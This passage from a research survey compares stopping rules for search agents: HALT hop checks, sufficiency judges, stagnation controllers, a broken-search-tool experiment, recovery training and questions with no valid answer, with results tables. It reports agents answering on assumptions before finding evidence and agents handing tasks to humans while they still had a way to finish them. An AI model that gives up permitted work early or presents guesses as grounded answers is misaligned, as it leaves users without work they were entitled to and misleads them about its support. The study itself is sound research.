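The check is also less reliable when search is poor. With a weaker keyword search on BrowseComp-Plus, gpt-oss-120b scored 37.3% using the original overlap formula, below the 38.7% for a simple majority. A different overlap formula scored 44.0%, and the paper bases its claim of a clear advantage on that version. In another test, where the document collection no longer covered the questions, overlap scored 60.0%, above the 58.7% for a simple majority but below the 60.7% for giving longer answers more weight.

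A stopping rule that requires a minimum overlap could prevent an agent from accepting a guess when its searches have found nothing. It would also reject correct answers the agent recalled from memory and send it back to a source that may not contain them. Unless the harness also limits retries and lets the agent abstain, it would accept fewer unsupported answers but waste more searches.

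## HALT and sufficiency judges: stopping when the evidence is complete

However confident the model is, a sufficiency rule ends the search only when the agent has sufficient evidence, meaning retrieved text that contains everything needed to derive the answer. The rule checks for missing evidence because an answer can repeat the words of a retrieved page that settles only part of the question.

### How HALT checks each hop

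Roh and Han (2026), in *HALT*, add such a rule to a search agent without changing the agent itself. HALT stands for Hop-Aligned Loop Termination, and it works in four steps:

1. Before the search starts, a small model reads the question and lists the facts that the search must establish, usually one per hop. These are the hop claims.
2. After each search, a second small model, the verifier, compares every claim with every new sentence. It labels each pair as a match, a partial match (typically the right page but not the fact itself) or no match.
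3. Each claim keeps the best label it has received so far.
4. The harness ends the search once every claim has a match.

The question about the 1979 Shakespeare film, for example, involves two claims. The first is that a certain poet wrote *Whale Nation*, and the second is that this poet had a main role in a 1979 film of a Shakespeare play. The searches and labels below are invented.

| Search | New sentence | Model's answer | Claim 1 | Claim 2 |
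|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Heathcote Williams wrote *Whale Nation* | Titus Andronicus | Match | None |
| 2 | *Titus Andronicus* is a tragedy by Shakespeare | Titus Andronicus | Match | None |
| 3 | *The Tempest* is a 1979 film by Derek Jarman | The Tempest | Match | Partial |
| 4 | The film stars Heathcote Williams as Prospero | The Tempest | Match | Match |

After the second search, the model has given the same answer twice, so a rule that relies on a stable answer could stop there with the wrong film. HALT continues because no evidence supports the second claim. But it also uses up a fourth search after the model has reached the right answer.

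The verifier reads one claim and one sentence at a time, so it doesn't check that the hops connect. The model that writes the claims may not have the poet's name, in which case a sentence about a different poet in a 1979 film could match the second claim. Two later systems examine the evidence as a whole. In *Harness-Search* (2026), an auditor tries to write the answer from the evidence whenever the agent attempts to finish. If a fact is missing, unsupported or unconnected to the rest, the auditor reports the problem and sends the agent back to search. *Knowing When the Evidence Is Enough* (2026) uses chains of if-then rules to decide whether the retrieved text suffices.

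### What HALT saves

Roh and Han tested HALT on agents built from the 3- and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5, with 1,000 questions per dataset and at most eight searches. Each search covered only the paragraphs supplied with the question, which always included the evidence. The claims came either from the question alone or from the benchmark's notes on which facts support the answer. Each cell gives the change in searches, then the change in exact match in percentage points.

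| Agent | Source of claims | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultihopQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | Benchmark notes | −45%, −0.9 | −37%, +1.5 | −20%, +0.3 |
| 3B | Question alone | −18%, −0.1 | −17%, +0.3 | −2%, −0.1 |
| 7B | Benchmark notes | −9%, −0.5 | −6%, +0.6 | −7%, −0.2 |

A working system has no benchmark notes, so the second row is the realistic one. The 7B agent had less to save because it nearly always ended its own search before the limit.

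Roh and Han allowed a loss of up to two points. All the results met this standard except the 3B agent's on HotpotQA with benchmark notes, where the test couldn't rule out a larger loss. The standard is loose for MuSiQue, where the 3B agent scored 8.3% without HALT, so a two-point loss would be almost a quarter of its correct answers.

On 100 HotpotQA questions, claims written from the question cut the average time from 47 to 41 seconds, even though the verifier processed at least 5,000 more tokens per question than the agent saved by searching less. The time fell because the verifier's tokens are faster to process than the ones the agent would have written.

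### HALT against simpler rules

A fixed cap did about as well as the realistic version of HALT. The table shows exact-match scores for the 3B agent, with the average number of searches in brackets.

| Rule | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultihopQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added rule | 30.6% (5.7) | 18.2% (5.5) | 7.6% (5.5) |
| Three searches | 29.4% (3.0) | 18.4% (3.0) | 6.6% (3.0) |
| Five searches | 30.9% (5.0) | 18.7% (5.0) | 7.6% (5.0) |
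| HALT, claims from the question | 30.5% (4.7) | 18.5% (4.6) | 7.5% (5.4) |

A cap of five was slightly more accurate on all three datasets and used about 0.1 more searches on average. Roh and Han object that a cap can't test whether the evidence is sufficient. That is true, but in this experiment the test helped very little. With HALT, though, nobody has to choose the right cap in advance.

HALT was also compared with a generic sufficiency judge, which asked the same 3B model whether the evidence was enough and stopped the search when the probability of "yes" was above 95%. The judge saved more searches than HALT on HotpotQA (28%) and MuSiQue (10%), but fewer on 2WikiMultihopQA (13%). HALT's F1 was 1.9 points higher on HotpotQA, where the judge often stopped too soon. FLARE made about 75% fewer searches than the agent with no added rule, but its exact match score on HotpotQA was 6.3 points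 lower.

The verifier seems to respond to what the sentences mean. With the benchmark's claims, HALT ended 68% of the HotpotQA runs early. That share fell to 20% when Roh and Han swapped in claims from other questions, and to 8% when they shuffled the words in the retrieved text. Checking every hop also matters, because a rule that accepted any single match would have ended 77% of the runs after the first search.

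### Agents that answer before the evidence is complete

The same check can show that an agent has stopped too soon. When the 7B agent chose to stop, some of HALT's claims were still unmatched on 51% of HotpotQA questions, 64% of 2WikiMultihopQA questions and 79% of MuSiQue questions. Roh and Han made the agent continue on these questions until it had matched every claim or made eight searches. Exact match on the continued HotpotQA questions rose from 16% to 32%. Across all questions in each dataset, exact match rose by 8.2, 2.7 and 4.3 points, respectively.

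Much of this gain came from searching more, regardless of when the search stopped. Always continuing to eight searches gave 31% in the HotpotQA group, almost as much as stopping when the claims were matched. On MuSiQue, claims written from the question produced a gain of 3.6 points, although only 14 of the 723 extended runs matched all their claims. Those 14 runs can explain at most about 1.5 of those points. HALT helped here mainly by picking out the runs worth extending.

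Shao, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Agents Know How to Ground, Recover, and Assess?*, looked for premature answers in 28,493 runs by small search agents. Their benchmark, SeekBench, counts evidence as good if a judge model finds a search's results both sufficient and clear. Four agents trained by reinforcement learning answered without ever reaching good evidence in 35.3% of runs, compared with 63.1% for the model they were trained from. The trained agents' answers were correct 31.6% of the time with good evidence and 8.4% of the time without it.

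According to an appendix, the trained agents answered before reaching sufficient evidence in 76.5% of runs, more than twice the earlier figure. The two figures seem to measure the same thing, because an answer ends the run. The rates for the four individual agents range from 22.6% to 46.1%, which fits the lower figure.

Even the lower figure is uncertain, because the judge compared the results with the agent's latest query, not the original question. It could therefore rate evidence as good when it covered only the first hop of a two-hop question, which would hide some premature answers. It could also miss cases where several incomplete results were sufficient together.

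Stronger agents make a similar mistake on other tasks. In *DOGBENCH*, Liu, Silva and colleagues (2026) asked agents including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 to update software documentation after reading the code. In 33% of 1,267 submissions, the agents stopped before finding decisive evidence and made plausible assumptions instead.

### How much a better stopping time could save

HALT's savings depend on how often an agent searches after it could have answered. Luo (2026), in *When Should Multi-Round RAG Stop?*, measured this for the 7-billion-parameter version of Search-R1. Luo left the agent, the search tool and the limit of four searches unchanged. At each point in a recorded run, Luo used a separate prompt to get an answer from the evidence so far. Luo never fed that answer back into the run, so only the stopping time could vary.

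The agent made 523 searches on 200 HotpotQA questions, and it could already have answered correctly before 143 of those searches (27%). On 60 questions, the extra searches were merely wasteful. On another ten, the agent could have answered correctly earlier but ended with a wrong answer.

Luo then calculated two limits with hindsight. Stopping at the first correct answer would have raised exact match from 46.5% to 51.5%. Stopping early only on questions the agent eventually got right would have removed 131 searches, or 25%, without losing a correct answer. A fixed budget can't achieve either result, since exact match was 43% with two searches per question and 46% with three.

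A sufficiency judge can't be expected to reach these limits. With the prompt, the model answered 18.5% of questions correctly before any search, so some early answers came from memory or luck, and a judge would have had no evidence to approve.

### Why a small loss of accuracy did not mean safe stopping

Luo's judge follows *S2G-RAG* (2026), in which a model decides whether the evidence is sufficient and, if not, lists what is missing. *S2G-RAG* uses the list to write the next query. Luo used the list only in training, to make the judge focus on specific gaps, and the agent still wrote its own queries. The harness stopped the search the first time the judge's score for "sufficient" passed a threshold.

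Listing gaps seems to make the judge more cautious. In an early test, a judge trained only to say yes or no became better at ranking sufficient above insufficient evidence, but exact match fell from 36.5% to 31.5% because the judge stopped too readily. A version that also listed gaps scored 35.5%. Caution matters because one false "yes" ends the run, and each check, like each of BrowseConf's retries, is another chance to make that mistake.

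Luo set a maximum loss of two points before testing the final judge on 800 new questions. Searches fell 3.7%, from 2,081 to 2,004. Exact match fell from 44.9% to 44.3%, and the judge passed because the 95% confidence interval for the loss ran from zero to 1.25 points.

But the judge ended only 69 runs early, and in 27 of these (39%) the evidence did not yet give the right answer. In six of the 27, stopping early turned a correct answer into a wrong one. In the other 21, it did not change the score, in some cases because the agent would have been wrong anyway.

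The two-point tolerance applies to the average over all 800 questions, so it allows a loss of 16 correct answers, even though the judge stopped the search early on only 69 questions. Almost a quarter of those stops could therefore have prevented a correct answer while the average loss stayed within two points, although the confidence interval makes the formal test stricter. A judge that almost never stopped a search would pass even if all its stops were wrong. The same 27 stops would also lose more correct answers with a better agent, because it would have answered more of those questions correctly if allowed to continue.

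The threshold didn't transfer well either. Luo chose it on 100 questions, where 10 of the judge's 11 "sufficient" verdicts were right. On the new questions, only 62% were right. The judge also has to run before most searches, and Luo did not measure whether saving 77 searches made up for these extra calls.

A trained judge can also learn the wrong cue. Liu, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *CaRT*, trained a small model to decide when a simulated doctor had asked a patient enough questions. The model rarely stopped before training. After ordinary training on examples of when to stop, it became more likely to stop as the conversation grew longer, whether or not the patient had given the crucial answer.

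Their remedy was to train on pairs of conversations that differed only in the last question and answer. The right decision was to stop if that exchange made a correct diagnosis much more likely, and to continue if it didn't. The model can't distinguish the two by length, so it has to use the content. After this training, its tendency to stop rose sharply when the useful answer arrived. Liu, Qu and colleagues show these patterns in three example conversations about medical diagnosis. The examples reveal a risk for search agents but not how common it is.

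### Acting when the search stops progressing

Soudani, Lingg and colleagues (2026), in *When Deep Research Agents Stagnate*, built a controller that can act before the evidence is complete. It follows four signals:

- **Novelty** is the share of the latest results that the agent has not retrieved before.
- **Coverage** is the share of the question's conditions that the evidence meets, with half credit for a condition partly met.
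- **Query change** measures how far the latest query differs in meaning from the previous one.
- **Closeness to the question** measures how near the query is to the original question, as a guard against drift.

If a search returns five documents and one is new, novelty is 0.2. If the evidence fully meets two of four conditions and partly meets a third, coverage is 2.5/4, or 0.625.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 uses the signals to decide whether to let the agent continue, intervene with a criticism of the search so far and a very different query, or stop the search and make the agent answer. The table gives results on BrowseComp-Plus.

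| Agent | Accuracy alone | With controller | Searches alone | With controller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebWeaver | 47.8% | 51.3% | 75.0 | 50.7 |
| Tongyi-DeepResearch | 37.9% | 47.9% | 77.8 | 33.6 |
| ReAct | 35.7% | 39.1% | 35.3 | 25.4 |
| GLM-4.7 | 32.0% | 34.9% | 50.3 | 36.8 |
| AgentCPM-Explore | 30.5% | 29.7% | 29.6 | 21.7 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 23.0% | 26.4% | 28.3 | 27.0 |
| AgentCPM-Report | 11.7% | 12.0% | 14.4 | 18.2 |

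Some of these agents probably gained because a stronger model, Claude, wrote their new queries. But WebWeaver and ReAct already ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and still gained about 3.5 points each, although only WebWeaver's gain was statistically significant. Tongyi-DeepResearch may have gained most because it often fills its context before answering, and the controller made it answer sooner.

Novelty was the most useful signal. Without it, the controller cut Tongyi-DeepResearch to 18 searches and GLM-4.7 to 15, and their accuracy fell to 45.6% and 26.9%. Removing coverage did not harm the two most accurate agents. WebWeaver scored 51.8% with 42 searches, and Tongyi-DeepResearch scored 49.1% with 31.

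The controller ended 61.5% of the BrowseComp-Plus runs. Compared with the same agent working alone on the same question, these runs found more gold documents in 35% of cases and fewer in 18%. Soudani and colleagues conclude that the controller does not cut off productive searches, but the 18% probably includes some that it did cut off and others that found fewer documents because of ordinary variation between runs.

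### When the evidence never becomes sufficient

A sufficiency rule stops the search only when the evidence is complete. If the source lacks a necessary fact, a correct judge finds the evidence incomplete after every search, and the agent continues until it stops on its own or reaches its limit.

When Roh and Han replaced the supplied paragraphs with a search of all of Wikipedia, the 3B agent's exact match on HotpotQA fell from 30.6% to 10.9%. HALT ended only 6.4% of runs early, down from 67.6%, and saved 4% of searches. On the questions where HALT stopped the search, 39% of the answers were right, compared with 9% on the rest.

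On the remaining questions, HALT did not stop the search, and the agent kept searching and then gave an answer that was usually wrong. Roh and Han describe HALT as abstaining on these questions, but only the stopping rule abstained. The agent could have treated unmatched claims as a reason to withhold those answers, though the claims in this test came from the benchmark's notes.

Better judgement of the evidence would not remove the problem. In the worked example at the start of the report, the agent always recognises the answer when it finds it, but still does better by giving up after a few failures. Missing evidence alone doesn't show when to give up, because the agent sees the same thing whether the fact is absent or the next query would find it.

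A second rule therefore has to end searches that are failing. It could count distinct failed attempts, or act on stagnation as Soudani and colleagues' controller does. Checking only whether results are new is not enough, because a drifting agent can keep finding new documents. A safer sign of failure is several different queries in a row without satisfying any more of the question's conditions. The harness also has to enforce the rule, since Zhang and colleagues found that agents rarely stop when they judge the results useless.

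The second rule also needs a suitable response for when it stops the search. Soudani and colleagues' controller forces an answer, which is reasonable on BrowseComp-Plus, where every question has an answer. *Knowing When the Evidence Is Enough* includes harder questions, whose evidence has been deleted from the collection. A perfect sufficiency rule would never end the search on such a question, and a forced answer could only be a guess or come from the model's memory.

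## An experiment with a search tool that stops working

An agent can usually detect that its search results are useless, so in principle it could stop using a failing source without help. Zhang and colleagues tested whether agents do this. They deliberately made a search tool fail and recorded each agent's assessment of the results separately from its next action.

### How the tool fails

The questions come from HotpotQA. Each has its own collection of ten paragraphs, two of which contain the facts needed to answer it. The agent works in the ReAct format and can take at most eight actions, including its final answer. The standard prompt doesn't mention this limit or that an unanswered question counts as wrong.

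When the tool fails, it returns a paragraph from another question's collection. The agent gets readable text and no error message, but the text almost never helps. Each agent faced every question under six conditions:

- The tool works throughout.
- The tool never works.
- The tool fails once, twice or three times and then recovers (three conditions).
- The first two results are real, and all later ones are useless.

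An agent that quits at the first useless result does not do well in all six conditions, and neither does one that never quits. The overall score is the average accuracy across the six.

Zhang and colleagues tested four open models (Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B), the trained search agent Search-R1, and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5. Most answered 300 questions, but Sonnet 5 answered 100.

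To collect an agent's judgments, the harness copies the conversation after each result, asks the copy for one word, "useful" or "useless", and then discards the copy. The agent never sees the question, so it can't affect the agent's next action. The open models often comment on results in their own reasoning, and in a sample of these comments, 87% to 96% agreed with the one-word judgments.

### Judging correctly and searching on

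Every agent whose judgments the researchers recorded called a failing tool's results useless 97% to 100% of the time. Most agents also recognized useful results. When a needed paragraph first appeared, they called it useful 77% to 98% of the time, although Qwen2.5-7B did so only 57% of the time. Search-R1, however, also called 89% of a working tool's results useless, so its judgments are not very informative.

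The agents rarely acted on these judgments. With a tool that never worked, five of the seven agents answered at most 7% of questions after judging its results useless five times in a row. Qwen3-8B answered 1 of 292 and Qwen3-32B answered 19 of 284. The others nearly always kept searching until they ran out of actions.

Claude Haiku 4.5 would have gained the most from stopping. It reached five useless judgments on each of 284 questions but voluntarily answered only one of them. When the harness forced it to answer at that point, it got 114 right. The smaller models would also have done better to stop. Their forced answers were right 15% to 17% of the time, while continuing led to a right answer at most 7% of the time.

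Optimism about the next search may not fully explain why the agents kept going. Zhang and colleagues asked the three smallest models for their chances of success if they continued and if they answered at once. Qwen3-8B overestimated its chances if it continued, but Qwen2.5-7B overestimated its chances if it answered. By Llama-3.1-8B's own estimates, answering was the better choice at 595 points, yet it answered at only 32 of them. These estimates are rough.

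*DeepStress* (2026) lowered the quality of the documents that search agents received. Agents based on GPT models generally responded by searching more, especially at high reasoning effort, while most specialised open-weight agents hardly changed.

### Telling a stop on evidence from a stop at a deadline

Accuracy alone doesn't show why an agent stopped. Suppose the tool never works. One agent answers after five useless results, and another always waits until its last action, here the eighth. If both answer from memory, they get the same score, but the second makes two more searches than the first. With a limit of 16 actions, the difference would be ten.

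Checking whether agents answer more often after longer runs of failures doesn't settle the matter either, because a longer run also takes more time. If an agent always answers at its sixth action and its first five searches fail, it would seem to be responding to the failures.

Zhang and colleagues therefore compare decisions at the same step in two groups of runs. In the first group, the agent has judged every result useless. In the second, it has judged the latest result useless but an earlier one useful. Their measure, Δ, is the share of runs in the first group in which the agent answers, minus the same share in the second group.

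Suppose we look at the decision after five results, with 100 runs in each group. In the second group, only the second result was useful. The numbers below are invented.

| The agent's habit | Answers when all five were useless | Answers when the second was useful | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts useless results in a row | 60 | 10 | +0.50 |
| Often answers at this step, whatever it has found | 30 | 30 | 0 |
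| Waits for its last action | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Answers once it has found something | 5 | 25 | −0.20 |

The published figures combine the decisions after three, four, five and six results, and leave out the last action. Even a rule that always stops after five useless results scores only about 0.4 on this scale, because it can't stop after the third or fourth result.

A negative Δ can be reasonable, since an agent that has found something useful has a good reason to answer. Without help, the four open models scored between −0.11 and −0.02. Zhang and colleagues also fitted a statistical model that separates the effect of earlier useful results from the effect of the current run of useless ones. For the three smallest models, each further useless result lowered the chance of answering by 1 to 2 percentage points.

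Claude Sonnet 5 was the only agent whose decision to stop depended partly on the evidence without prompting. It scored +0.12 on a version of Δ based on when the tool failed. When the tool never worked, it answered 69 of 100 questions. In a separate run, a rule that forced it to stop after five useless judgments applied on 65 questions. But without this rule, it had used up its actions on 29 of those 65.

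### What the prompts changed

If the agents lacked some information, adding it to the prompt should help. The table shows the average accuracy over the six conditions, with Δ in brackets.

| What the agent gets | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard prompt | 19.2% (−0.11) | 26.3% (−0.02) | 44.8% (−0.06) | 50.9% (−0.07) |
| Permission to use memory | 21.3% (−0.16) | 26.9% (−0.19) | 42.3% (−0.32) | 51.7% (+0.01) |
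| Permission and a stated budget | 32.8% (−0.18) | 31.2% (−0.10) | 46.4% (−0.20) | 58.1% (0.00) |
| Permission and a stopping rule in words | 20.6% (−0.31) | 26.7% (+0.09) | 43.9% (−0.18) | 52.6% (+0.08) |
| Stated budget and a price per search | 32.6% (−0.18) | 31.7% (−0.17) | 45.8% (−0.19) | 57.5% (+0.09) |
| Running count of useless results | 36.0% (−0.24) | 26.6% (−0.14) | 42.6% (−0.15) | Not run |
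| Enforced rule | 23.7% (+0.33) | 32.8% (+0.37) | 47.4% (+0.33) | 57.2% (+0.33) |
| Stated budget and enforced rule | 37.5% (+0.21) | 33.7% (+0.27) | 47.8% (+0.20) | 57.8% (+0.19) |

Allowing models to answer from memory barely changed the accuracy of the two weakest. It made Qwen3-8B answer earlier, but often too early. When the tool would have recovered after three failures, the model answered 55% of questions before seeing any real result.

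The budget prompt tells the model that it has eight actions, that an unanswered question counts as wrong, and how many actions remain. It raised accuracy for all four models, much as a counter helped agents on BrowseComp. But when the tool never worked, the three smallest models gave 51% to 79% of their answers at the last action. Doubling the limit moved their typical answer from the eighth action to the sixteenth. Qwen3-8B then made 12.0 tool calls per question instead of 5.8, and its accuracy with the broken tool went from 20% to 18%.

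Qwen3-32B used its budget better, typically answering at the sixth action. However, it answered about as often when it had found something useful as when it had found nothing. With a budget of 16 actions, it typically answered at the seventh and made 46% more tool calls, but it was no more accurate.

Another prompt told the agents to answer from memory after five useless results in a row. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-32B partly followed this instruction. The other two models answered early regardless of what they had found.

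With a penalty of 0.05 points per search, the three smallest models still waited for the deadline. Claude Haiku 4.5 responded much better. On the 200 questions in this comparison, its accuracy was 52% with the standard prompt, 56% with the rule stated in words, 61% with the enforced rule and 66% with the penalty. It answered almost every question, whether or not the evidence had run out.

Some of that lead comes from output-format fixes that the standard and enforced-rule runs lacked. The price prompt also states the budget and allows the agent to use memory, so the price may not be what helped. Still, a prompt was enough to make this agent answer in time, even though the timing of its stops didn't depend on the evidence.

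The running count tested whether agents lose track of how many useless results they have received in a row. After each result, the harness wrote the agent's judgment and the current count into the conversation, then asked the agent whether to continue or answer. Δ stayed negative for all three models tested. Qwen2.5-7B became much more accurate, but it did so by stopping early regardless of the count.

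More reasoning also led to earlier answers. With its reasoning mode on, Qwen3-32B answered 97% of questions when the tool never worked, up from 11% with it off. When the tool recovered after two failures, the model answered 47% of questions before getting any real result. Reasoning raised average accuracy over four of the conditions from 46% to 54%, but lowered it from 58% to 53% with a stated budget.

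The last option was a backup search tool, which the prompt described as slower and more expensive but worth using if the main one gave no useful results. When the main tool never worked, Qwen3-32B switched to the backup by the fourth action in 95% of runs and Qwen3-8B in 73%, usually after the first useless result. Llama-3.1-8B switched by then in only 17% of runs, and its accuracy was 5%, compared with 50% when the main tool worked.

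Leaving after one useless result is sensible if a working alternative is available, but it does not raise Δ, which only covers decisions made after at least three results. The backup test therefore shows a serious problem in Llama-3.1-8B and, to a lesser extent, in Qwen2.5-7B, but not in the two Qwen3 models.

### What the enforced rule gains and loses

Under the enforced rule, the harness makes the agent answer after five "useless" judgments in a row. This makes Δ positive by design, so the important results are accuracy and the number of searches.

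Average accuracy rose by 2.6 to 6.4 points for the open models and 9.7 points for Claude Haiku 4.5. Most of the gain came when the tool never worked, where accuracy rose from 1% to 15% for Qwen3-8B, from 3% to 27% for Qwen3-32B, and from 0% to 38% for Haiku. Claude Sonnet 5 rose from 40% to 51% in that condition, but its average gain of 2.2 points over all six conditions could be due to chance. Doubling the action limit didn't change when agents typically answered.

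The main findings held on 300 new questions and on FEVER, a set of claims to verify, where the rule raised accuracy by 13 to 20 points. Gains are easier to achieve on FEVER because a random guess is right half the time.

Much of the improvement comes from getting the agent to submit any answer. A version of the rule that replaced the agent's judgments with random ones, keeping "useless" equally frequent, produced a good part of the gain. The real judgments added only 1.1 to 2.9 points over the random ones for the three smallest models. For Qwen3-8B, with no penalty for extra searches, the best simple policy in hindsight was to force an answer after seven results, which gave about 39% accuracy over four conditions, compared with 37% for the enforced rule. A harness that forces an answer at the limit may therefore get most of the accuracy, while the evidence-based rule mainly avoids unnecessary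 searches.

The harness may not need the agent to judge the results either. Zhang and colleagues tried a detector that labels a result useless if fewer than a quarter of the question's content words appear in its first 400 characters. It did about as well as the agent's own judgments. Average accuracy was 22.4% with the detector and 23.7% with the agent's judgments for Qwen2.5-7B, 32.8% with either for Llama-3.1-8B, and 48.4% and 47.4%, respectively, for Qwen3-8B.

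But unrelated paragraphs are easy to detect. In another test, the failing tool returned paragraphs that were on the question's topic but didn't contain the answer. Qwen3-8B then scored 12% with no rule, 14% with the word-overlap detector and 19% with its own judgments. Llama-3.1-8B scored 5%, 6% and 14%, respectively. Word overlap can detect a tool that has broken completely, but it helps little when the results only look relevant.

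The agent's own judgments require three to five extra model calls per question. If each call counted as much as a search, the rule would be less efficient than the budget prompt. The harness can avoid most of these calls by checking the agent's reasoning for phrases that dismiss a result. This gave accuracy within one point of the original rule for three of the four open models. It didn't work for Qwen2.5-7B, which rarely comments on its results.

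The rule does the most harm when the tool recovers late. When the tool failed five times and then worked, the rule cut Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 41% to 20% and Qwen3-32B's from 43% to 29%. After five failures, an agent still has two searches and an answer left, just enough for a two-hop question. The two weaker models lost no accuracy, but they rarely answered correctly in this condition even without the rule. The best limit depends on the source, as in the worked stopping model.

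### How far the results reach

The collection has only ten paragraphs, and eight actions are few compared with the dozens of searches agents make on BrowseComp-Plus. The failures are also artificial. Real tools often return outdated or incomplete pages, which are harder to recognise as failures. When the search tool returned the question's own pages with the supporting facts removed, agents called them useless 76% to 97% of the time. After five such judgments, the open models still answered only 5% to 21% of questions.

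The value of stopping depends on how much the agent can answer from memory. HotpotQA's questions cover facts that many models have seen in training, so Claude Haiku 4.5 could answer 40% of the questions it had failed to research. On recent facts like those in *LiveBrowseComp*, which models can rarely answer from memory, forcing an answer would save searches but produce almost no correct answers.

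The experiment also didn't penalize wrong answers. By the formula for abstention, an answer that is right 40% of the time is better than no answer only if the penalty for an error is less than 0.67 points. For the smaller models, the limit is about 0.2.

The evidence on frontier models is thin. Zhang and colleagues tested the two Claude models with fewer prompts than the open ones, and tested Sonnet 5 with only the standard prompt and the enforced rule. They used newer models, including Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6-sol, to label data but didn't test them as agents. Sonnet 5's partial success suggests that stronger models may stop more sensibly, but testing one model on 100 questions can't establish a trend.

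### Whether judgment fails too

*From Inertia to Objectivity* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that agents judge search results less objectively when they wrote the query themselves, and calls this inertia bias.

They ran queries through Google and had three people decide what an agent should do next, based on the titles and short descriptions of the results. They kept only the cases where all three agreed. In 245 cases the results were clearly irrelevant and the agent should search again, and in 209 at least one page was worth opening. Each model saw every case twice, once in a conversation showing that it had made the search and once with the same results presented as outside information. The table shows how often the models chose the right action.

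| Model | Irrelevant results, own search | Irrelevant results, outside information | Relevant results, own search | Relevant results, outside information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 68% | 82% | 95% | 92% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 66% | 87% | 98% | 90% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31% | 62% | 98% | 96% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20% | 59% | 98% | 86% |
| GPT-4o | 4% | 25% | 100% | 92% |

Models opened pages more readily after their own searches, whether or not the pages were relevant. Presenting the results as outside information prevented many useless visits, but it also made the models skip some good pages.

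This seems to conflict with the broken-tool experiment, where agents judged their own searches almost perfectly. The copied conversations in that experiment included the agent's queries, so it knew the searches were its own. But the Google test records only the model's next action, not how the model judged the results. A model that misjudges a bad page gets the same score as one that recognises the page is bad but opens it anyway. In an appendix, *From Inertia to Objectivity* reports that agents often keep choosing pages they have already recognised as irrelevant, so they fail to act on their judgment, as in the broken-tool experiment.

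Both explanations can be true. An agent's history may distort its judgment when results are ambiguous, and an agent that judges correctly may still fail to act on that judgment. The first effect is possible with the on-topic failures, which agents judged less accurately than unrelated paragraphs. Asking models for a judgment as well as an action in both versions of the Google test would help distinguish the two effects.

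The correct behavior also differs between the tests. In the Google test, an agent should search again when the results are irrelevant. An agent that always searches again would get full marks on those cases but would never stop using a broken tool.

The proposed remedy is a filter that is given the task, the query and the results but not the rest of the agent's history. In a test on 50 questions from GAIA, the agent averaged 9.8 searches without a filter, 8.9 with a filter given the full history and 7.6 with the proposed filter. This is some evidence that history affects judgment, though the test is small.

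The filter is part of a larger system that also checks the final answer. With GPT-4o, the system scored 61.8% on GAIA and used 33% fewer tokens than the agent it was built on, which scored 54.9%. Removing the filter lowered accuracy by 2.4 points, or four questions out of 165.

### Training agents on injected errors

An agent might learn to respond to failure through training, without a rule in the harness. *Retry, Switch, or Abstain?* (Chen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested this with customer-service tasks, in which an agent uses tools to look up and change orders. Up to a limit, each tool call had a 40% chance of going wrong. Some failed calls returned an error message, such as a timeout, while others returned outdated, incomplete or false data with no warning.

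The training tasks came in three kinds. In some, retrying the same tool could work. In others, the harness blocked a tool permanently and the agent had to switch to an equivalent one. The rest were impossible because every useful tool was blocked.

The researchers used reinforcement learning to train a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters on 937 tasks. They also wrote recovery notes for its prompt. The notes listed alternative tools, past recovery rates and rules such as retrying before giving up. The table shows the share of 402 new tasks that the agent completed.

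| Agent | No failures | Failures, standard tools | Failures, with alternative tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 64.3% | 20.1% | 31.9% |
| Original with notes | 65.3% | 36.9% | 43.6% |
| Trained | 64.5% | 26.4% | 38.8% |
| Trained with notes | 63.9% | 40.8% | 45.5% |

Training helped, but the notes helped more. Most of their benefit came from the rules and the list of alternatives. Shuffling the recovery rates made no clear difference.

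These agents often gave up too soon, the opposite of the main problem in the broken-tool experiment. Even with the notes, the original agent handed 52.5% of the tasks with failures to a human while it still had a way to finish them. The trained agent without notes did so in 41.7%. When a tool was permanently blocked, the trained agent completed 35.3% of the tasks and the original agent with notes completed 16.8%. The comparison isn't exact, because an agent's own choices determined whether it ran into the blocked tool.

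The kind of failure may explain part of the contrast. A timeout is an explicit error, and the prompt gives the agent the option of passing the task to a human. A broken search tool keeps returning text, so the agent has to decide for itself that the text is not useful.

In Chen and colleagues' study, completing a task earned up to one point and partial progress up to 0.3, but correctly giving up earned nothing. After they added impossible tasks to the training, the agent handed over a third of its tasks, up from 24%. This increase doesn't show that the agent chose the right tasks to hand over, so the study didn't show that training teaches an agent when to abstain. The final test left out impossible tasks because its scoring had no way to reward an agent for recognising them.

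## Questions that have no answer to find

The broken-tool experiment used questions with known answers, so an agent that stopped searching could still answer correctly from memory. Other questions have no answer to remember, because nobody knows the answer yet, or because the question assumes something false or leaves out a detail that the answer depends on. Even with a working search tool, an agent can succeed on these questions only by explaining what is wrong with them.

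### Where the question breaks

Xie, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *HopRefusalBench*, tested ten models on 889 multi-hop questions without a valid answer. They took flawed single-step questions from existing datasets and followed links between Wikipedia pages to add sound steps before or after the flaw. There are three kinds of flaw:

- The answer is unknown (317 questions), as with the host of the 2050 Olympics.
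- The premise is false (486 questions). One question asks about the league of the team that Bo Jackson currently plays for, but he retired from professional sport in the 1990s.
- The question lacks context (86 questions). One asks which criteria "we" had to meet when "we" adopted the euro, without identifying the country.

The flaw can be in the first, middle or last step. Each agent could search a 2018 copy of Wikipedia up to eight times, and no instruction mentioned refusing. A refusal counted as correct only if it gave the right reason. Correcting the premise or asking for the missing context also counted.

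The table shows the main outcomes for seven of the models. "Answered anyway" means the model treated the question as sound. "No reply" means it used all eight searches and returned nothing. In the few remaining runs, the model refused but gave a wrong or vague reason.

| Model | Correct refusal, no search | Correct refusal, search | Answered anyway, no search | Answered anyway, search | No reply, search |
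|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 41.4% | 42.9% | 52.9% | 50.6% | 4.6% |
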